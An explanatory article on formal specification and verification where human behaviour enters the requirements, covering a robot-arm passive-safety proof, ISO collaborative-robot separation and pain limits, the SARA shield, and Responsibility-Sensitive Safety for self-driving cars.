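# Can properties that depend on human behaviour be formally specified for AI systems?

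## What a formal specification is and where people enter it

A formal specification is a requirement written in a mathematical language, so that any modelled behaviour of a system either meets it or breaks it and nobody has to use judgement. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the steps, that the system meets its specification. Chip makers use it routinely, and programmers have applied it to device drivers and cryptographic libraries.

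The requirement for a chip concerns signals and memory, but requirements for some systems also concern what people do, feel, believe or want. Examples are a robot that works beside a mechanic, a car among pedestrians and a chatbot that must not deceive its users. Researchers disagree about how much of this human element a formula can express.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to a proof: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to verify. A program called the verifier outputs yes or no depending on whether the property holds, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which the property fails. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes this as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that the model M satisfies the property P in environment E. E contains all the proof's assumptions about the system's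 surroundings, including those about people.

### A robot arm and a hand

Suppose a factory wants a robot arm that has always stopped by the time it touches a worker's hand. The usual language for such a requirement is temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, build its formulas from atomic propositions, statements that are simply true or false at a given moment. Ordinary connectives (and, not, if-then) join these, along with a few operators for time: G for "always", F for "eventually", U for "until". With two propositions, *touch* and *stopped*, the factory's requirement is short:

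G (touch → stopped)

Temporal logic can state a rule such as "at every moment, if the arm is touching the hand, the arm is at rest." Signal temporal logic, a related language, works on measured quantities and clock time, so it can also express a deadline in seconds and grade a run by how close it came to breaking the rule. The 2025 survey *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* counted 90 papers that state robot properties in temporal logic, far more than use any other language.

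The formula allows contact when the arm is at rest, because no controller could prevent a worker from leaning on it. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves the equivalent property for wheeled robots. It calls the property "passive safety", which means that if the robot's speed is not zero, its distance to every obstacle is greater than zero. The arm's requirement is the same condition in contrapositive form, that if the arm's distance to the worker is zero, its speed must be zero.

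Their reasoning carries over to a simplified arm that moves straight towards the hand at speed v, brakes at rate b and may need up to ε seconds to react. While reacting, the arm covers a distance of εv, and while braking, v²/(2b). It comes to rest after ε + v/b seconds. If the hand never moves faster than V, it covers at most V(ε + v/b) in that time. The arm may therefore carry on only while the gap d satisfies

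d > εv + v²/(2b) + V(ε + v/b)

and must otherwise brake. (Mitsch and colleagues have further terms, because their robot may be accelerating when it notices the obstacle.) The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout: while the arm moves, the gap exceeds v²/(2b) + Vv/b. The reaction allowance covers whatever happens before the brakes engage. Once they do, the required gap shrinks exactly as fast as the real gap can shrink at worst, so the real gap cannot reach zero before the speed does.

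Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. An arm at 1 metre per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, reacts within 0.1 seconds and expects hands at up to 2 metres per second needs a gap of 0.8 metres. Let a hand come from just beyond that distance at 3 metres per second instead. It meets the arm after about a fifth of a second, while the arm is still moving at nearly half a metre per second. Nothing malfunctioned and the proof contains no error. The factory never had a proof of G (touch → stopped) by itself. It had a proof of this:

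G (hand speed ≤ V) → G (touch → stopped)

The left side is the assumption and the right side is the guarantee. If the assumption always holds, the guarantee always holds. Tumova and colleagues describe the same pattern in automatically constructing robot controllers, where the program searches for behaviour that satisfies "environment assumptions imply goal".

Under a literal reading of the implication, one fast gesture by a worker in the morning makes the left side false for the whole run, so the formula is satisfied even if the arm strikes workers all afternoon. Mitsch and colleagues instead put the limit in the model, which contains no run where an obstacle exceeds V, so their theorem doesn't cover such runs either.

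Stronger guarantees require more assumptions. Passive safety allows a robot to stop somewhere that makes a collision unavoidable for the other party, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved a "friendly" version, in which the robot leaves obstacles room to stop as well. This proof assumes a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time for the obstacle. If the obstacle is a person, someone would have to supply a figure for how quickly people notice a robot and pull back. The theorems keep V and the other limits as symbols, so they hold for any values, and whoever installs the machine chooses the values. For industrial robots, safety standards help installers choose.

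A machine can monitor whether its assumptions hold. The simulated robot in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) operated on the fixed assumption that obstacles move at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and it began to brake when it detected a faster one within a set radius. It had no collisions when obstacles stayed under the limit and the radius was large enough. Faster obstacles hit it even at a radius that was ample for slow ones, although tuning the radius to the obstacles' speed reduced the number of collisions. Such monitoring recovers part of the protection, but the robot can detect that its assumption is false only after the obstacle is already moving too fast.

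The invariant argument above is an example of theorem proving, which suits continuous motion. The other main method is model checking, which automatically searches all the states of a model for a violation. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads a run step by step and tracks whether the formula still holds. It then combines the automaton with the model of the system and searches the resulting graph for a path that leads into an endless loop. In model checking, such a path is a bad run, and if there are none, the property holds. Tumova and colleagues use the same search to find good plans.

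### Writing, meaning and proving

Asking whether a property can be formally specified raises three separate questions: whether anyone can write the property as a formula, whether the formula means what people intended, and whether anyone can show that a system satisfies it.

Attempts to write a formal specification already fail for some everyday abilities. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. They add that for tasks resembling the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, writing one is "perhaps even impossible". They advise specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving. That requirement is easy to write formally, but the car still has to detect people, and a detection error now shows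 up as a failure to keep the distance.

It is harder to test whether a formula captures the intended meaning, because a formula can be exact and still wrong. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reader expects 1, 2, 3, 4, and another expects 1, 3, 4 because the 2 occurred twice. Either version takes a line or two to formalise, and only the user knows which one is right. Experts also miss errors of meaning. The paper reports that expert reviewers labelled a specification for finding the elements common to two lists "strong", although a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. Everyday words also have to be given exact meanings. In one requirement for a robot that helps people dress, *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) replaced "timely" with "within 30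 seconds", on an expert's judgement.

The arm's formula has a similar gap. An arm that never moves satisfies it, and so does one that comes gently to rest against a hand and traps it against the bench. The usual way to rule out the motionless arm is to add a second formula requiring that the work eventually gets done, and Mitsch and colleagues did prove that their robots can still reach their goals. To rule out the trapped hand, someone has to think of that case and add a further requirement.

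AI is making the proving step easier. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that success rates in automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% within a year, and that AI could produce code together with its proof in 82% of attempts in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Proof is attractive because, as *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) explains, it covers every possible input, while a test covers one. However, Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects results showing that no general procedure can decide non-trivial properties of all programs, and that checking even simple properties of common neural networks can take an extreme amount of computation. As Großmann acknowledges, these are worst-case results, and a particular property of a particular system may be easy to check.

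Even when proofs are easy to produce, people still have to read the statement being proved. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is enormous, but once a machine has checked it, a person only needs to confirm that the short formal statement means the same as Fermat's. The arm's statement is about hands rather than whole numbers, so a reader has to compare it with a workshop.

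Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification shows that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification. Validation checks that the specification and the models match the world and what people wanted. Mitsch and colleagues state that a proof "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic". Someone has to measure the speed of workers' hands to find out whether it exceeds V, because even a better theorem prover cannot reveal this.

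### The places people occupy

In the arm example, the worker's hand is part of the environment, so the proof must include an assumption about how it moves. The hand is also what the arm might injure. In other cases, people are operators who control or supervise the system. The driver of a partly automated car, for example, belongs as much to the system as to its environment. People can also be the standard of good performance, as in the Turing test or a rule that an automated car must drive as well as a careful human. They are also the source of the goal, like Lahiri's user with the list, or the people from whose choices a system learns what to pursue.

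One person can enter a specification in several of these places at once. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) sorts the people in and around a self-driving car into passengers, drivers of other vehicles, and pedestrians and cyclists. A cyclist is both part of the car's surroundings and a possible victim. A passenger chose the destination, so is a source of the goal as well as a possible victim. The distinction matters because each place requires different knowledge. A specification needs a prediction of behaviour for people in the surroundings, a measure of harm for possible victims, a description of what people do well when they are the standard, and some access to what they want when they are the source of the goal.

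For the predictions, someone has to choose a human model, a mathematical description of what people may do or how likely they are to do it. The speed limit V is a worst-case bound, which allows the hand to do anything within a physical limit. Such a bound yields the hand's reachable set, all the positions it could occupy within a given time. The arm must stop before its own reachable set meets the hand's. Worst-case bounds require no psychology, but they can be useless. Seshia and colleagues warn that in city traffic, a model that allows every conceivable behaviour produces so many spurious failures that the verifier's reports stop being informative.

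Task models describe the steps a person is supposed to take and then add errors, such as skipping a step or taking it too early. Probabilistic models attach a likelihood to each thing a person might do. They are often Markov decision processes, in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities, so the proof gives a probability of success rather than a guarantee. Other models are built from data, such as the driver models that Seshia and colleagues built from experiments with people in driving simulators.

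Models of rational choice treat a person as someone pursuing a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would explain a person's behaviour. The result depends on the amount and quality of the data, and on which features of the situation the designer thought to include.

### Why nobody verifies the whole

Kress-Gazit and colleagues, fifteen researchers from robotics and formal methods, name three difficulties that set people apart from other parts of an environment.

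One point where people enter a formal specification is the choice of what to require. A rehabilitation robot should keep a patient upright without helping so much that the patient gets no exercise, but a model that tracks only positions and forces has no term for "too much" help. On a motorway slip road, "no collisions" is an obvious requirement, but a car could satisfy it by waiting until no other vehicle is near, which is impractical on a busy road. People also need to see that a robot is safe before they trust it, which may require a wider margin than safety alone. When the group wrote, it found very few formal specifications of good interaction to build on.

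People also adapt, growing less cautious around a familiar machine, cutting corners and passing closer to obstacles. They tire over a day, and their abilities improve or decline over months. The robot may be adapting to them at the same time, and each can cause further changes in the other. A value of V measured in a worker's first week with the arm may therefore be too low by the sixth month, possibly because the arm has behaved well enough for the worker to become less careful.

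People also vary more than robots of a given type do, and there is no typical human. The group calls even finding the right parameters for this variety "a seemingly impossible task", but sees some room for simple general-purpose models, such as those in driver-assistance systems that treat staring or a lack of eye movement as a sign of sleepiness.

They conclude that verifying a complete human-robot system is unrealistic because of the uncertainty of physical systems, the peculiarities of people and the interaction between the two. They still see a use for proof, but ask that every model state its assumptions about the human, the robot and the setting, so that the limits of the guarantee are visible and designers can make the system fail gently when an assumption breaks. They also expect engineers to combine proof with monitoring and testing, since testing can handle far more realistic situations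 but guarantees nothing. The arm theorem fits this advice well enough, since it covers one property under one stated assumption about people and critics can see what to challenge.

### Three positions on AI safety

There is a much larger dispute about whether the approach could extend from robot arms to the safety of AI in general. *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, a 2021 essay for people considering a career in the field, describes three possible views. If safety is *formally specifiable*, someone will eventually write down what safe behaviour is and find a version that a computer can work with. If it is *informally specifiable*, someone will write it down in mathematics or philosophy, but no computational version will be possible. If it is *nonspecifiable*, nobody will ever write it down.

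Verification tools can be applied only under the formal view. The essay's author doubts that the informal view can be justified as stated, since it is a strong claim that something could be mathematically precise and still, in principle, lie beyond the tools. The author proposes "intractably-formally specifiable safety" as a more accurate name, because a task that takes ten times the engineering effort is infeasible in practice. The author's own threat models lean towards the nonspecifiable side. The essay also warns that a proof against a poor specification can lead people to believe a system is safer than it is.

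Großmann has recently argued against a specification of aligned AI, meaning AI that acts in accordance with human intentions or values. Großmann argues that people disagree about what the target should be, that their behaviour would be incomplete evidence of what they want even if they agreed, and that the target moves, partly because AI systems change the preferences by which people will later judge them. Alignment therefore has no unique and fixed object for a formula to capture. *The Specification Trap* (2025) takes a position in between. It accepts that values can be represented formally but sees the problem in closing the specification, because a system under optimisation can escape the region that a fixed definition marks out.

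These arguments are strongest against a single formula for human values. Großmann grants that systems can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and "at rest when touching a hand" is a very narrow objective. Requirements about consent, distress or deception fall between these extremes, and an argument about human values in general does not settle whether they can be specified. The problem of a moving target does arise on a small scale on the factory floor, where a worker reaches faster once the arm has become familiar.

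The 2021 essay recommends looking for components and subproblems worth verifying, even if no one ever achieves an overall guarantee of safety. A reader who builds software-testing tools goes further in a reply to *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, arguing that writing safety properties in code is worth the effort even without a proof, because it clarifies what people want and lets a computer search for counterexamples.

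## Industrial robots beside people: distance and pain limits

For industrial robots, an international standard gives a value for V, the highest speed that the proof allows for a worker's hand. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work next to people without a fence. In February 2025 ISO moved most of it into ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for robot installations. The revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

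Two methods in these documents turn "do not hurt the worker" into numbers. Speed and separation monitoring makes the robot stop before anyone can reach it. Power and force limiting lets the robot touch people, provided the contact stays below a limit tied to the onset of pain. In the British edition of the 2025 text, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the annex on separation distance is normative, so anyone who claims to comply has to follow it, while the annex on contact limits is informative, meaning it offers guidance.

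The numbers apply to a narrow group of people. BSI describes the setting as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, where the people near the robot are working adults. ISO's summary, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), excludes medical and care robots, prosthetics, machines that lift or carry people, and service and consumer robots accessible to the public. The standard would not cover the same arm in a hospital or a shop. Even in a factory, it covers an arm on a mobile platform but not the hazards of the platform's movement. The committee avoided the phrase "collaborative robot" because engineers can verify only a whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task.

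### Stopping before anyone arrives

Under the first method, the robot must begin to stop once a person comes closer than the protective separation distance:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

A robotics company's blog post, *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019), explains the terms. The table applies them to a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The standard speed for an approaching person is 1.6 metres per second. The last column shows the distance needed if the person approached at 3 metres per second.

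| Term | What it allows for | Person at 1.6 m/s | Person at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | the person's approach while the robot reacts and brakes | 0.64 m | 1.20 m |
| Sr | the robot's travel before it starts to brake | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Ss | the robot's travel while it brakes | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| C | how far a hand can enter the sensor's field before the sensor reacts | depends on sensor | same |
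| Zd | error in the person's measured position | depends on sensor | same |
| Zr | error in the robot's measured position | depends on robot | same |
| Total without C, Zd and Zr | | 0.89 m | 1.45 m |

The first three terms come from the arm's inequality, with V set to 1.6. The other three allow for imperfect measurement. The guarantee is the same as the arm's.

Suppose somebody jogs towards the robot at 3 metres per second. The robot starts to react when the person is 0.89 metres away, which is 0.56 metres too close. They collide 0.23 seconds later, while the arm is still moving at 0.57 metres per second. The measurement terms do not reliably make up the difference, because the errors they allow for may occur at the same time.

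The speed of 1.6 metres per second comes from ISO 13855, a standard on how far from a machine to place light curtains and other safeguards. This is the speed of a person walking up to the machine, and people can move faster.

Even with this modest speed, the method can greatly reduce how much work the robot does. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* reports that engineers often calculate one worst-case distance from the robot's top speed and heaviest load, and install a scanner that stops the robot whenever someone comes within that distance. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) simulated such a rule for close work at a shared table. A robot that stopped whenever a person came within 1.17 metres of its base covered only 6.8% of the path it would have covered unhindered.

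### Permitting contact below the onset of pain

Power and force limiting allows the robot to keep moving near people, so the specification needs a measure of harm. ISO/TS 15066 gives limits for 29 body locations, from the forehead to the calf. It limits force (in newtons) for blunt contact and pressure (in newtons per square centimetre) for contact through a smaller surface. It gives separate values for impacts, in which the force rises and falls quickly, and for clamping, in which the force persists.

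A robot controller needs a speed, so the standard converts the limits by treating the tissue as a spring of stiffness K. A spring that absorbs energy E pushes back with a force of √(2KE), which means that a force limit F corresponds to an energy limit of F²/(2K). When a robot part of effective mass m meets a body part of mass h at relative speed v, the energy available to compress the tissue is ½μv², where μ = mh/(m + h). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

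v = F/√(μK)

For a pressure limit, F is the pressure multiplied by the contact area.

A robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms (an invented figure) may hit a hand at about 1.3 metres per second if the hand is free to recoil. This speed follows from the standard's values for a hand, a mass of 0.6 kilograms and an energy limit of 0.49 joules. If the hand lies against a table and cannot recoil, the calculation uses the arm's full 10 kilograms and the speed limit drops to 0.31 metres per second. For a face trapped in the same way, the energy limit is 0.11 joules and the speed limit is 0.15 metres per second.

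### Where the pain limits came from

The pressure limits for clamping come from an experiment on volunteers at the University of Mainz. *Pain threshold map*, from Germany's statutory accident insurance (DGUV), describes the experiment. About 100 people sat or stood in a frame while vacuum cushions held the body part still. A machine pressed a rounded plunger, 14 by 14 millimetres, against one of 29 points on the body and raised the force by 2 to 5 newtons a second. The volunteer pushed a button when the pressure first became painful. The team obtained about 9,000 usable measurements.

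DGUV calls the pain threshold physiological and psychological, and notes that it differs between people and in the same person at different times. Thresholds varied widely among the Mainz volunteers, with a mean of 17.9 newtons per square centimetre at the temple and a standard deviation of 10.0, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022).

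The limits therefore depend on whose pain threshold is used, and ISO/TS 15066 sets them at the 75th percentile of measured thresholds. Three quarters of those thresholds are lower, so most people would already feel some pain from a contact right at the limit. This is weaker than the rule as Behrens and colleagues paraphrase it, which allows no contact beyond the onset of pain.

The drafters estimated the other limits, for impacts and for clamping by blunt surfaces, from published literature, without such an experiment, and marked them as preliminary. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024) points out that the impact limits are twice the clamping limits.

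Behrens and colleagues set out to replace these estimates by testing 112 healthy working-age volunteers at 28 places on the body, using a plunger for clamping and a swinging pendulum for impacts. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense their muscles before a blow. The experimenter raised the pendulum's speed in steps of 0.05 metres per second, or 0.01 for the head, until the volunteer said "stop". Doctors ruled out blows to the neck muscle as too dangerous, so the group estimated the limit there from measurements at the temple.

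In these tests, the impact limit for blunt contact was between 1.1 and 2.7 times the clamping limit, depending on the location. Setting the impact limit at twice the clamping limit everywhere is therefore cautious for some parts of the body and far too generous for others. Thresholds also differed between men and women at some locations, and the group calculated its proposed limits for a workforce that is 70% male. For a workshop staffed by women, the same model gives lower limits at those locations. The group also notes that sensitivity varies even within small areas of skin, so each limit is valid only for the tested point.

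The stiffness values were as uncertain as the limits. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, report that the values in ISO/TS 15066 came from the same literature survey and that nobody had checked them by experiment. Their impact limit is 130 newtons for the forehead and 250 for the back of the hand, but the forehead is nearly five times as stiff, so by the spring formula it reaches its limit at about 0.04 joules and the hand at about 0.65. They warn that testing robots with the new limits and the old stiffness values would give wrong results and could endanger workers. They also cite a study in which pain began at a similar depth of indentation whatever the size of the object, but at different forces, so force may not be quite the right quantity to limit.

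The 2024 study also tested impacts, but on people who were free to move with the blow. A pendulum hit 37 men aged 19 to 32 on the upper arm and the thigh, with either a wedge or a cylinder. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports that the resulting limits were lower than those of ISO/TS 15066 but higher than those of Behrens and colleagues. Tests on young men at two body locations cannot establish the right limits, but both experiments suggest that the standard lets a robot hit people hard enough to cause pain.

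Contact limits could be set to prevent injury rather than pain. Behrens and colleagues expect pain limits to make robots slow, and they want the field to discuss injury limits instead. They cite early evidence that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the load at which pain begins, and none of their volunteers suffered even a slight injury. An injury limit would also be less subjective, since a doctor can see a bruise. However, it would still allow painful contact, and a worker whom a robot bumps many times a day might prefer the pain limit.

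### How SARA shield proves compliance

A robot with a fixed program repeats the same movements, so an engineer can measure its collision forces in advance. This does not work for a robot that chooses its own movements. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes a checking program, called a shield, placed between the robot and a controller that had learned by trial and error. The controller can output any movement, but the shield lets it through only after verifying it. This version made the robot stop before any contact. Thumm and colleagues extended it to permit contact below set energies and called the result SARA shield.

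The shield first calculates where the person could be. A motion-tracking system measures the position of each body part, and the shield encloses each part in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. It then enlarges the capsule to cover measurement error, delay and any movement at up to 1.6 metres per second. The enlarged capsule is the body part's reachable set. At that speed, a hand's capsule grows by 0.64 metres in every direction over the 0.4 seconds of the earlier example. (Designers of self-driving cars draw similar sets around other vehicles.) The shield also calculates a reachable set for each segment of the robot along its planned path.

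The shield checks a plan made up of one short step of the controller's proposed movement, followed by a fail-safe trajectory that brakes the robot to a complete stop along the same path. If the whole plan passes, the robot carries out the step, and the shield checks a new plan. If the plan fails, the robot carries out the fail-safe trajectory from the last plan that passed. The proof is by induction. The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe, and it never takes a step without a verified way to stop.

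For every robot segment, body part and time interval, the plan has to satisfy this condition, in which ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

no contact ∨ (free ∧ E < E_free) ∨ (¬free ∧ E < E_clamp)

If the two reachable sets do not overlap, contact is impossible and the first part holds. If they overlap, the shield checks whether the body part could recoil freely or the robot could clamp it against a wall, a table or another of the robot's segments. It can rule out clamping if the body part cannot reach the obstacle in time, if the gap is wider than the body part, or if the whole segment is moving away from the obstacle. When two body parts might touch, such as a pair of hands, the shield also treats them as one thicker part with the lower of their two limits.

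Finally, the shield calculates the kinetic energy E that the segment could have at contact and compares it with the limit for that body part, contact type and tool shape. The table gives some of these limits in joules. The limits for blunt tools come from the final draft of ISO 10218-2 and are the same for clamped and free body parts.

| Body part | Blunt surface | Edge, clamped | Edge, free |
|---|---|---|---|
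| Hand | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Lower arm | 1.3 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The limits are based on different harms. A wedge may strike a free hand with 2.0 joules, four times the limit for a blunt surface, because the wedge's limit marks the start of skin injury and the blunt limit marks the onset of pain. Whether the proof rules out pain or only skin injury therefore depends on the tool's shape. The figures for sharp shapes also come from tests on substitutes for the human hand, and Thumm and colleagues have to assume that human skin resembles that of an animal's dew claw. They apply the clamping figures to the arms and chest as well.

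### What the proof takes for granted

Thumm and colleagues explicitly assume that the tracking system's error and delay, and the robot's deviation from its planned path, stay within known bounds. They also assume that the shield has a map of everything the robot could clamp someone against, and that body parts are no thicker than those of the 95th percentile unless someone tells the system that a larger person is present. The proof covers only about the first half-second of a contact, and a separate mechanism has to release anyone the robot has clamped.

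The speed limit of 1.6 metres per second is open to question because people in these workspaces mostly reach rather than walk. ISO 13855 gives a higher figure, 2 metres per second, for hands at close range, and Thumm and Althoff used it for the earlier shield.

The paper presents the guarantee as covering arbitrary human motion, but it also assumes that people do not actively move into a painful contact. This assumption is necessary because the proof includes only the robot's energy. A 0.6-kilogram hand moving at the permitted 1.6 metres per second carries 0.77 joules, which exceeds the hand's limit of 0.49 joules even if the robot is standing still. Thumm and colleagues note that most work on power and force limiting makes the same assumption. It is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it excludes ordinary accidents in which a worker reaches quickly for a part without noticing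 the arm.

### What the experiments measured

Thumm and colleagues measured how much the shield slows a robot down. They recorded six people doing five tasks at a table, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, while the robot stood still, then simulated how it would have moved around them under different safety rules. With a blunt tool, the robot covered 92.6% of its unhindered path under SARA shield. The figure was 82.3% when the shield treated every contact as clamping, 59.2% when the robot had to stop before any contact, and 38.5% when it never exceeded 0.25 metres per second. People may behave differently next to a moving robot, so the group also ran the tasks with the robot moving. It then covered 93.7% of its path under SARA shield and 55.9% when it had to stop before contact.

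The collision tests used instruments in place of people. In the clamping tests, the robot pressed on a force sensor with adjustable stiffness, while the experimenters gave the shield input indicating that a body part was there. They made five measurements for each of four tool shapes and five body parts, and no force exceeded its limit. In the free-contact tests, the robot hit pendulums of 1.1 to 6.1 kilograms, and the energy it transferred always stayed below the set threshold.

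These results are good evidence that the robot obeys the limits, but they cannot show that a person would feel no pain, because the robot never made contact with a person in the tests. The force sensor is certified for ISO/TS 15066, whose stiffness values Behrens and Zimmermann found to be untested. No ISO standard provides force limits for the sharp tools, so the group had to calculate them from its own energy limits with the spring formula.

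### Objections to the standard's simple rules

Thumm and colleagues also argue that some of the simpler rules in ISO 10218-2 do not guarantee safety. One is to estimate the robot's effective mass as half its total mass. They cite experiments by Kirschner and colleagues showing that this is incorrect and that engineers should use the reflected mass, which is the robot's effective mass at the point of contact in its current posture. For a clamped body part, the permitted speed varies with the inverse square root of the mass, so if the reflected mass is four times the estimate, the robot should move at half the calculated speed.

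Another rule treats any contact as safe if the robot moves slower than 0.25 metres per second. At that speed, the hypothetical 10-kilogram arm has 0.31 joules of kinetic energy, nearly three times the limit for a trapped face. Thumm and colleagues report that measurements confirm that heavy robots exceed the force limits under this rule, and that even light robots can injure people at this speed if the contact is sharp.

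A study by Kirschner and colleagues found that the pain limits are too high to prevent skin damage when a sharp or edged tool clamps a body part. Behrens and colleagues explain that ISO/TS 15066 avoids this problem by forbidding sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot. Designers can easily follow that rule for the arm itself, but it helps less when the robot handles sheet metal.

These objections concern the final draft of April 2024, but they probably also apply to the 2025 standard, because ISO normally allows only editorial changes between a final draft and publication. The pain limits are easier to correct than the separation formula. They are in an informative annex, so an installer can already use lower limits, such as the replacements Behrens and Zimmermann propose.

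## Self-driving cars: assumptions about other road users

A robot arm can always meet its specification by stopping, even if a worker then walks into it. A car that stops on a motorway can cause a crash. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it, and they argue that a car in traffic cannot achieve this. In their example, a car on a motorway has other cars ahead, behind and on both sides, and it cannot avoid a collision if one of them steers into it. Any road with more than two lanes can put a car in that position, so a rule against ever being in it would keep the car off those roads.

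The three researchers, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, therefore replaced "never be in a collision" with "never cause a collision". Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts decide what is reasonable case by case, and the answer changes over time. Nobody could drive while preparing for the worst everyone else might do, so drivers assume others will stay within certain limits, which RSS defines numerically.

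Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a reading that agrees with how people understand the law and that engineers can prove a car obeys. It also had to let the car drive normally, since an overcautious car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. They started from five rules:

1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Never change lanes by cutting in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you the right of way, and do not take it.
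4. Take extra care wherever your view is restricted.
5. Prevent any accident that you can prevent without causing another.

### The safe following distance

The first rule becomes a minimum gap between a car and the one in front. Suppose the rear car is travelling at speed v and the front car at speed u. The front car may brake at any rate up to B. The rear car takes up to ρ seconds to respond, and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b.

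While responding, the rear car covers at most vρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of at most v + aρ. Braking takes it another (v + aρ)²/(2b). The front car covers at least u²/(2B) before it stops. If B is greater than b, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, because once the front car is the slower of the two, it stays slower. The initial gap must therefore exceed

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

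or zero, if the result is negative.

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one is by induction, like the proof for SARA shield. The rear car sets off only if the gap is safe. Before any collision, the gap must shrink to d, and the rear car then has ρ seconds to respond, after which it must brake at b or harder. The formula leaves enough room for this manoeuvre, so the rear car either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the car in front. If it stops, it may not set off again until the gap is safe. The same argument applies to the next dangerous moment.

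RSS defines a safe sideways distance in a similar way, and a situation counts as dangerous only if both distances are too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car on a multi-lane road responds properly to dangerous situations, no cars collide.

The table shows an example in which both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour). The rear car has a response time of 1 second, accelerates at up to 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 4. The columns differ only in how hard the front car may brake.

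| | Front car brakes at 8 m/s² | Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | Front car stops dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel while responding | 31 m | 31 m | 31 m |
| Rear car's travel while braking | 128 m | 128 m | 128 m |
| Front car's travel while braking | 56.25 m | 45 m | 0 m |
| Safe distance | 102.75 m | 114 m | 159 m |

A car that assumes the driver ahead will brake at no more than 8 m/s² keeps a gap of 102.75 metres. If that driver brakes at 10 m/s², the assumption is false, as it was with the fast hand in the factory. The gap is then 11.25 metres too short, and the rear car, braking at 4 m/s², hits the stopped car ahead at about 9.5 metres per second.

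The driver ahead has exceeded the braking limit, so RSS's fifth rule requires the rear car to take evasive action if it can do so without breaking its duties to others. Braking at 4.4 instead of 4 would be enough. If the rear car cannot brake harder or swerve, the driver in front is responsible for the crash under RSS's definitions, even if that driver was braking for a child.

RSS's rules for pedestrians are also based on responsibility. In a residential street, pedestrians have priority, and a car must be able to stop outside a 50-centimetre circle around a person who is standing still. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car may drive on the assumption that the person will stay on the pavement. If the person steps out while the car still has room to stop, the car must stop. If the person steps out later than that and the car hits them, the car is not responsible under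 RSS, so the guarantee can still hold in full.

### Putting the five rules into logic

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each RSS rule as a condition that the car can check now, such as whether the gap is large enough, and a response that keeps it safe from then on, such as braking. The safety proof assumes that other drivers act responsibly, and in return the car must act responsibly towards them. Hasuo proves rigorously that the car avoids the collision, but argues only informally that it acts responsibly, because the five RSS principles have no formal definition. The proof also excludes some events that none of the principles mentions, such as a comet hitting the car in front and stopping it at once.

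Each proof covers one scenario, here two cars in a single lane, and covering every scenario would take a huge number of proofs. When Hasuo wrote, the existing proofs were ordinary mathematical arguments that no computer had checked. Hasuo suggests using the rules much as SARA shield uses its checks. An unverified controller drives until a safety condition is about to fail, and then the proven response takes over. In scenarios without a rule, the unverified controller drives without this backup.

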